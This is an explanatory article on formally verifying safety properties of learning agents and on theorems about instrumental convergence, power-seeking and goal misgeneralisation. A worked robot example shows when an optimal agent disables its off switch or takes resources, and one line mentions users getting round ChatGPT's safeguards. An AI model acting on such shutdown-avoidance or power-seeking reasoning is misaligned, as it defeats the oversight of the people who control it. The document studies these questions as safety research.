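# Formal verification of safety properties for goal-directed learning agents and its limits

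## What a safety proof about an agent says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, compilers and operating-system kernels, where one fault can be expensive or fatal. Some AI researchers want to apply it to agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their environment and choose actions. Many agents pursue a goal, and many have learned how to act from experience, so no programmer wrote the rules they follow.

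Much of the concern about goal-directed learning agents rests on informal reasoning. For example, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals would lead capable agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Proofs can in principle confirm or refute such claims, but only for mathematically described agents and environments.

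### Agents, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this setting as a loop in which the agent acts, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to choose its next action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, which may be a lookup table, a short program or a very large neural network.

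The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent in an MDP sees the whole state. If it sees only part, the model becomes a partially observable MDP. Murphy calls computing an optimal policy for these models "wildly intractable".

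A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building. It can take a short corridor, which needs two steps, or a long one, which needs four. A vase stands in the short corridor, and the robot breaks it with probability 0.1 on the way past. The long corridor contains nothing breakable. The robot earns a reward of 1 on delivering the parcel and 0 at every other step, whether or not the vase is broken.

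The Markov condition requires the state to record whether the vase is broken as well as where the robot is. Eight states are enough: the starting point, the middle of the short corridor with the vase whole or broken, three positions in the long corridor, and the destination with the vase whole or broken. The robot has a real choice only at the start, and only the move into the short corridor has a random outcome.

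The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₖ is the reward after k steps and E is the expected value. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. Murphy also interprets it as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the short corridor is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the robot and the long one 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The robot prefers the short corridor for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because γ² is always greater than γ⁴ in that range.

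When there are few states and the designers know the transition probabilities and rewards, they can compute the best policy directly. Usually they do not know them, so the agent has to learn by trying actions, recording what follows and adjusting the parameters of its policy. The policy keeps changing as long as the agent is learning, so a proof about the current policy does not cover later ones unless it also covers the learning process. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model of their environment as they operate, one that verification tools can analyse and whose error relative to the real environment can be measured. Parts of this exist, but the whole is still a research programme.

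### Specifications and safety properties

A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The robot's reward function does not include the vase, so anyone who wants the vase protected has to specify that separately.

The classic definitions come from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. More exactly, every run that violates the property has a point after which no continuation could satisfy it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The vase never breaks" is a safety property.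 "The parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because a robot that hasn't delivered the parcel yet still could. "The parcel arrives within ten steps" is a safety property, because if the parcel hasn't arrived by step ten, nothing the robot does later can satisfy it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Liveness is typically proved by finding a quantity that shrinks with progress and cannot shrink forever.

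Temporal logic provides a notation for such statements. The operator G (in some texts □) means "always" and F (or ◇) means "eventually", so that G ¬broken reads "the vase is never broken" and F delivered reads "the parcel is eventually delivered". Each operator can replace the other with the help of negation: F broken is the same as ¬G ¬broken. They also combine, and G F delivered would require a robot on an endless shift to deliver again and again without ever stopping for good. For models with chance in them, PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual page for the specification language of a widely used verification tool, adds an operator P for probabilities. The requirement on the robot, in this notation, is

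P≤0.01 [ F broken ]

or in words: the probability of ever breaking the vase is at most 0.01. It is equivalent to P≥0.99 [ G ¬broken ].

A statement of this kind concerns the whole distribution of runs, so no single run can refute it. It therefore falls outside the 1985 definition, but AI researchers commonly count it as a safety property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses "safety" for whichever specifications of correct behaviour matter most.

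The policy that maximises the robot's reward violates the requirement by a factor of ten.

| Policy | Value | Probability of breaking the vase | Meets the 0.01 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.81 | 0.1 | No |
| Always long | 0.656 | 0 | Yes |
| Short with probability 0.1, otherwise long | 0.671 | 0.01 | Yes |

The robot that always goes short does exactly what its reward function favours, without any malfunction. The bottom row shows the best any policy can do within the limit, so the robot loses about 0.14 of its value by meeting the requirement.

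The table also shows why it matters whether a claim concerns one policy or all of them. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, explain that an MDP has no definite probabilities until a policy settles every choice in it. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has random transitions but no choices. Without a fixed policy, one can still compute the lowest and highest probabilities across all policies, which are 0 and 0.1 for the broken vase. PRISM checks an upper limit against the highest probability, so the requirement is false for the robot's MDP as a whole but true for the robot that always goes long.

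### The form of the claim

Every formal verification result has the form "this system, in this model, satisfies this property". Dalrymple and colleagues name three parts that such a guarantee needs: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They insist on the world model because without one a proof can relate only the system's inputs to its outputs. For example, one could prove that the robot never issues the command "enter short corridor" while its camera detects a vase, but proving anything about broken vases requires a description of what happens after the command.

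A correct proof can still be irrelevant to the world, and it can go wrong in the system, the model or the property.

The system described in a proof may differ from the one deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks compute with rounded numbers. The paper presents networks built to behave quite differently under the two kinds of arithmetic.

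The model may be wrong about the environment. For example, somebody may have put a second vase in the long corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each of the long corridor's four steps, this lower bound is about 0.96, which is too low to guarantee the 0.99 that the robot's specification requires.

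Finally, the property may leave out things people care about. A robot satisfies the requirement about the vase even if it scratches every wall in the long corridor or never leaves its charging station.

### Proofs, bounds, tests and arguments

A proof for all cases shows that no run the model allows violates the property. The proof holds even when an adversary picks the inputs, provided the model includes those inputs. For the robot in the long corridor, G ¬broken is trivial to prove, since no transition on that route leads to a broken vase.

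Often the best available result is a proved upper bound on the probability of failure. Within the model, this bound is as certain as any other theorem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term "guaranteed safety by design" both for systems that meet their specification outright and for systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and sound bounds at level 9. They treat a full proof as a bound of zero, and reserve level 10 for proofs short enough for people to read and check.

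Tests provide statistical evidence rather than a proof. Suppose engineers do not know which corridor a learned policy prefers, so they watch the robot make deliveries. A robot that always takes the short corridor would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 deliveries without breaking anything, so 20 clean trials are weak evidence of safety. If the true probability of a breakage were above 0.01, all of 299 trials would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time. After 299 clean trials, the engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the robot meets its requirement, provided that the trials were independent and the conditions of use match those of the test.

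The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the tolerable risk, so a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded at NASA that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software, because they require an impractical amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human having to step in, and infer that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. They add that the estimate could no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Testing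 is even less reliable against adversaries, who look for the inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, drew the general conclusion in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, because a program has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Hillel Wayne discusses an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing every one proves it correct. The robot's eight-state model is also small enough to check exhaustively.

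Informal arguments, such as the usual case for instrumental convergence, do not include a world model or an exact description of the agents they concern. They can give a reason to expect some behaviour and help engineers decide which failures to look for, but they yield no number, and no machine can check their steps. However, they apply to systems that nobody yet knows how to model, and much of the concern is about such systems. Some critics think the world is too complex for a usable model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but making an assumption explicit only makes it easier to dispute, not more likely to be true.

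### Soundness and completeness

According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a verification program may return that a property holds, that the system violates it, or that its status is unknown. A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier returns that it does. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it recognises every true property as true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a complete algorithm must produce either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

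Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "holds" is complete in the weaker sense. Testing is more like the second program. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for bad inputs that answers "holds" when it finds none is complete, because it finds none when none exist. It is also unsound, because it gives the same answer when bad inputs exist but it misses them.

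Simplification is usually what makes a sound verifier incomplete. For example, a verifier might save effort by merging the two corridors into one and assuming the worst breakage probability, 0.1, for it. The merged corridor is an over-approximation, a model that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more, so any limit that holds in the model also holds for the robot. However, the model also gives a figure of 0.1 for the long route, so the verifier cannot certify a policy that is in fact harmless. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes sound verification as ruling out missed violations while tolerating false alarms. A false alarm wastes some of the designers' time or makes them discard a policy they could have used, whereas a missed violation leaves them with a certificate for a robot that breaks vases.

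Users of a sound verifier do not need to trust every part of it. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. An untrusted program, even an AI system, can therefore search for the proof, and people need to understand only the checker.

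## Instrumental goals: the informal argument and the theorems

The informal case for instrumental convergence goes back to Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis and listed five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

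### The premises

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom never carefully formulates the argument from this thesis to catastrophe. It needs roughly the following premises:

- The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve this goal best.
- Capability does not determine the goal. A very capable agent might want nothing except paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
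- For a wide range of goals and situations, staying in operation, keeping the same goal and having more resources raise the chance of achieving the goal.
- Capable agents are therefore likely to pursue these things.
- People control the off switch and depend on the same resources, so the pursuit brings the agent into conflict with them.

Critics mostly attack the inference from what would be useful to agents to what they will pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with many goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help him with many goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly observes that a billion dollars would be useful to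 him, but that he is unlikely to try to earn it, given the time and the risk of failure. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The premise about chances also has a gap. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A formal model defines promotion, usually as an increase in expected value.

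### The robot's off switch

Suppose that a person switches the delivery robot off on its way with total probability p, and that the robot then never delivers its parcel. Before leaving, the robot can disable the switch, which takes one step. Shutdown brings neither reward nor penalty. The short corridor is the better route in either case, so the two policies have these values:

Comply: (1 − p)γ²

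Disable: γ³

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, complying is worth 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648 and disabling the switch is worth 0.729. In general, disabling is optimal whenever γ³ > (1 − p)γ², which simplifies to p > 1 − γ, so the threshold for this robot is p = 0.1.

This condition does not depend on the parcel. For a task that takes k steps and gives any positive reward r, the values are (1 − p)γᵏr and γᵏ⁺¹r, so k and r cancel when the two are compared. A robot that fetches coffee or inspects pipes would disable its switch under the same condition, which makes this a very small example of instrumental convergence.

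The calculation also shows how Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit differ. For any p above zero, a disabled switch would raise the robot's chance of delivering the parcel, but the robot has reason to disable it only when that gain outweighs the one-step delay. At p = 0.05, complying has a value of about 0.770 and the robot leaves the switch alone. If disabling took n steps, the condition would be p > 1 − γⁿ, so at p = 0.2 the robot would spend two steps on the switch but not three. A higher γ lowers the threshold, and with γ = 0.99, a shutdown probability just above 0.01 is enough to justify a one-step delay.

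### A model of resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask when an agent will take resources from a part of the world that it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent also allocates resources, such as energy, materials or machines, among the regions. A region's allocation determines which actions the agent can take there, and each action may use up, return or produce resources. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

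The agent's utility, a number that measures how well it has achieved its goal, depends only on the final state and is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out a strategy with the highest achievable utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. The model is finite and deterministic.

A null action produces no new resources, but it can still change the region. A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region that never loses resources and produces new ones at least once. The term is meant for activities that eventually return the resources they use, such as building solar panels, but the formal definition is stricter and requires every step to return what it uses. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if it uses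 only resources that the strategy leaves idle.

Theorem 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an optimal strategy that has only null actions in the region and replace those actions with the cheap lunch. The agent then has at least as many resources at every step as it had before, so it can carry out the rest of its plan unchanged. The agent is indifferent to the resulting change in the region, so the new strategy is exactly as good as the old one. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if the region offers one, the result holds whatever the agent's goals are elsewhere.

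Let u be the utility of the best outcome the agent can achieve outside the region without any resources from it. Theorem 2 shows that if a cheap lunch in the region supplies the resources for a plan worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because a strategy that takes none can achieve at most u outside it. Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the same conclusion follows whenever the plan is worth more than u + Δ.

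For example, suppose an office along the robot's route contains a spare battery. The robot can deliver one parcel on its own charge and two with the battery, and each delivery adds 1 to its utility. Then u = 1, and the plan that uses the battery is worth 2. A robot that is indifferent to the state of the office takes the battery in every optimal strategy. So does a robot whose utility varies by less than 1 with the state of the office, even if somebody there needs the battery.

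In a remark on Theorem 1, Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that to rule out interference in a region to which the agent is indifferent, one would at a minimum have to check all the partial strategies there and show that none is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. A partial strategy is a complete plan of actions and resource allocations for the region. Ten actions per step give 10²⁰ action sequences over twenty steps. A verifier need not list them all, because an invariant such as "no action in this office ever produces anything the robot can use" covers them together. But the invariant has to hold for every possible use of the office, including uses that no designer thought to put in the world model.

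The paper's worked example is the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of m cells that each contain a 0, a 1 or an X. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose that region h has weight zero and that the other regions contain at least m zeros. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h except possibly one. If two were left, the agent could burn one of them and use the energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If h has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. If people live in h and prefer some particular pattern of bits, the agent destroys the pattern in both cases, because its utility function favours more 1s without limit.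 An agent that valued the original pattern in h highly enough would leave it alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer earlier writers who expected no conflict. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, however plentiful resources are elsewhere, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than it gains, and on Earth every square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that intelligent agents would cooperate because trade benefits both sides. The model's agent trades only as long as trade yields more than taking the resources by force.

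The reply to Tipler is convincing for an agent that gives up almost nothing by collecting resources, but agents usually give up more than they do in the model. In the model, only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the reply on trade depends on how powerful the agent is, and that Waser is right as long as trade is the easiest way to get resources from people.

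### Power and "most reward functions"

The best-known theorems about instrumental goals use the MDPs of reinforcement learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary the reward function. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V\*(s, γ) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s under a reward function R. The power of s is the average of this quantity over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

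POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

If the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can step into any of three rooms and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. These figures depend on the distribution. If the off state were the only one that ever carried a reward, it would be the most powerful state.

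Turner and colleagues argue from symmetry to avoid choosing a distribution. Suppose that the robot can end its run switched off, in the mail room or in the laboratory, and that these outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If an assignment makes "off" best, swapping the rewards of "off" and the mail room makes the mail room best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many make a room best as make "off" best. Of the six possible assignments, two make "off" best and four make a room best.

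The general definition of "most" follows the same pattern. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is defined in the same way. A quantity f is at least as large as g for most reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members with f > g as with f < g. Members with f = g are ignored, the others count equally, and an even split is enough.

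Turner and colleagues prove that state s has at least as much power as state s′, in this sense, if the options available from s include a relabelled copy of the options available from s′. Under some further conditions on which states the agent can reach, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions. These results apply at every discount factor, but few environments are symmetrical enough to satisfy their conditions exactly.

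Another group of results applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an infinite future, so that temporary losses do not matter. Suppose such an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever. For any one of these states, most reward functions lead the agent to end up elsewhere. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown in such models. The robot's threshold fits this result, because 1 − γ falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

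The theorem does not make power-seeking optimal by definition. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast to a state with power 2/3. But under uniformly random rewards, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and northeast with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

The theorem also does not determine which policy is optimal for a particular reward function. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The delivery robot's optimal policy takes a 10 per cent risk of breaking one. Both statements can be true because the robot's reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, while most permutations of that reward differ between the two cases.

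Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad objects that the shutdown result helps explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but gives no reason to think that an agent would try.

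### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome from set A or set B with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation turns every parameter that favours A into a parameter that favours B. If there are n such permutations and no two of them produce the same parameter, at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour B as favour A.

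An optimiser is retargetable in this sense, and so is a cruder procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses A, regardless of its parameter, is not retargetable. For the robot with one off state and two rooms, n = 2, which matches the count of four assignments against two.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. They consider rewards based on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. There are far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions lead an optimiser to leave. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out. No choice of reward makes it leave, so it is not retargetable away from the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms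 are more retargetable, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

The result depends on what the permutations rearrange. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five opening moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the rewards belong to the moves themselves, four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down. If the rewards belong to later outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because the player has to be alive to reach most outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for agents rewarded for the moves themselves. They also exclude agents that are not retargetable at all and agents whose goals match human interests.

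### The choice of measure over goals

"Most reward functions" describes a count, which can be used as a probability in forecasts about a real agent only if every permutation of a reward function is equally likely to arise. Designers try to write good reward functions, so some permutations may be more likely than others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that it may still be hard to find one of the permutations that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

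Thorstad thinks the number of value permutations that favour an action has almost no bearing on behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that an agent that learns its values is in a similar position if its training is reasonably good.

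The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot can shut itself down in any of 100 parking bays, and the model treats each bay as a separate outcome alongside the mail room and the laboratory. If one outcome has the highest reward, shutdown is now best in 100 of every 102 permutations, instead of one in three. Thorstad's version is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

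He argues that defenders of the theorem must accept one of two conclusions. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers could avoid the danger by building one. If agents would instead treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, including when they face shutdown. The theorems remain valid mathematics, but the objection shows that a modeller can obtain either tendency by redrawing the states, so any forecast needs an independent reason for choosing one set of states over another.

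### Goals drawn at random

Philosophers have also approached the question through decision theory, without MDPs. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether the agent would be biased towards a given option, meaning that it would choose that option from a menu of n with a probability above 1/n. He finds three biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Having more choices is not the same as having more power in the ordinary sense, and Gallow adds that a longer menu can be a burden, since it takes longer to consider and may cause resentment in others.

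*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Its agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, with utilities drawn at random. Tarsney assumes only that the distribution of utilities treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes an agent indifferent to everything. Unlike the earlier theorems, his results do not depend on discounted rewards or on a particular kind of environment.

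In this setting, an agent's power is the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. Tarsney compares two positions, t and t′, in four ways.

| Relation | Position t is more powerful than t′ if | A random agent chooses t |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | t offers every lottery that t′ offers, and more | More often than t′ |
| Interiority | every lottery of t′ lies strictly inside the range of t | With probability 1 |
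| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as often as t′ |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More often than t′ |

The result for interiority has a short proof. The best lottery available at t′ lies strictly inside the range of t, so the agent at t can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and do better than it could at t′. The agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach t.

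Tarsney argues that survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation a surviving agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing. This does not really conflict with Gallow, who asks which option an agent would choose once costs are included. Tarsney himself says that real options rarely stand in the inclusion or interiority relation, because most choices involve trade-offs. For example, the robot can no longer deliver the parcel at step two if it disables the switch, but it can't be certain of delivering at all if it leaves the switch alone. Neither choice includes the other, so the inclusion theorem does not apply, and we need the calculation with p and γ to determine which one the robot would choose.

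No better definition of power would solve this problem completely. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions correctly predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions and works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, such as ten. In the first position, the agent can remove any one outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

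The thesis has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find this attractive, unless its alternatives were already very good or gaining such power required very large sacrifices. If future AI agents instead live in a world of many competing powers, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of little use in predicting their behaviour.

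He also notes that an agent can have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If four friends order a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to defer. He leaves open when such conflict gives an agent a reason to disempower others, so his theorems do not establish the premise about conflict with people.

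### Shutdown and goal change inside the model

All these theorems treat the agent as separate from its environment. The agent chooses actions from outside, and nothing that happens inside the model can change how it chooses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this standard assumption unsatisfactory and say it makes self-preservation awkward to study. They can represent the agent's death only by stipulating that its actions have no effect once certain regions enter certain states. Models with a permanent off state rely on a similar stipulation.

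That choice can change the result. The robot calculation assumed that shutdown was permanent. Suppose instead that the person switches the robot back on three steps later and it resumes its journey. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, complying is worth 0.648 + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.766, which is more than the 0.729 from disabling the switch. The robot complies as long as the pause lasts no more than six steps. A proof that treats shutdown as permanent therefore does not apply to a robot whose owners routinely restart it.

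The separation matters for goal preservation too. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change, so they never have to decide whether to protect them. Gallow allows desires to change and finds a bias towards preserving them, but with exceptions. For example, an agent might want only to press the left button as often as possible, when pressing the right button would preserve that desire and pressing the left one would reverse it. The outcome then depends on how the agent's present and future choices interact, and preserving its present desire may not be the best way to satisfy it.

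*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. This argument is about what rationality requires, and an agent that uses its present goal to score every future, including those in which the goal has changed, will still usually protect that goal. Whether trained systems choose this way is a separate question.

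*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid random goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from assumptions about persistence. Gallow's objections to sampling desires at random therefore do not apply to that step. But the paper accepts Gallow's point that the direction of an incentive, without its magnitude, is not enough to predict behavior. In the robot's case, any positive p is enough for the incentive, but predicting what the robot will do also requires the discount factor, the length of the shutdown and how much the robot loses by disabling the switch.

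## What it means for a trained agent to have a goal

The theorems on instrumental goals apply to agents that maximise a given function. For example, if the delivery robot maximises its discounted reward, it disables its off switch whenever the probability of shutdown is above 1 − γ. But if the robot's policy is a neural network, training uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters until it does well in the situations it meets. The trained network then turns observations into actions without using the reward function. This process does not guarantee that the network's choices maximise the reward, especially in situations that never came up in training.

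The calculation remains correct, but its premise may not hold for the trained robot. The robot might leave the switch alone even when disabling it would increase its reward, because it never tried the switch during training. Or it might press the switch even when shutdown is very unlikely, because buttons opened doors in training and the switch looks like a button. Likewise, a proof that some reward function gives an agent no reason to touch its switch does not show that a network trained on that function will leave the switch alone.

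### Four meanings of "goal"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap is optimised for keeping water in a bottle, because a designer chose it for that purpose, but it does not optimise anything itself. In the paper's terms, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A network that classifies images is the product of optimisation but usually not an optimiser. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one is an optimiser, and is called a mesa-optimiser if it arose through training. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so observing its behaviour is not enough to find out.

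"The robot's goal" can therefore mean four things:

| Meaning | Technical term | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | Base objective | 1 for delivering the parcel |
| The function that its behaviour fits best | Behavioural objective | Perhaps "reach the east end of the building" |
| A goal represented inside the network | Mesa-objective | Perhaps the same, perhaps none |
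| What the designers want | Intended goal | Parcels in the right room and nothing broken |

The robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, so it already differs from the designers' intention. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the task of making the reward match that intention, and "inner alignment" for the task of making a mesa-optimiser's internal goal match the training reward.

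Every system has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for exactly the actions it takes and 0 for all others. Every agent therefore maximises some function, and nothing follows from that fact alone. A theorem can predict instrumental behaviour only if it uses a function of outcomes that still describes the agent's choices when its circumstances change.

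### Goal misgeneralisation

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such failures in real agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known is in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. At test time, the researchers put it in random accessible places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

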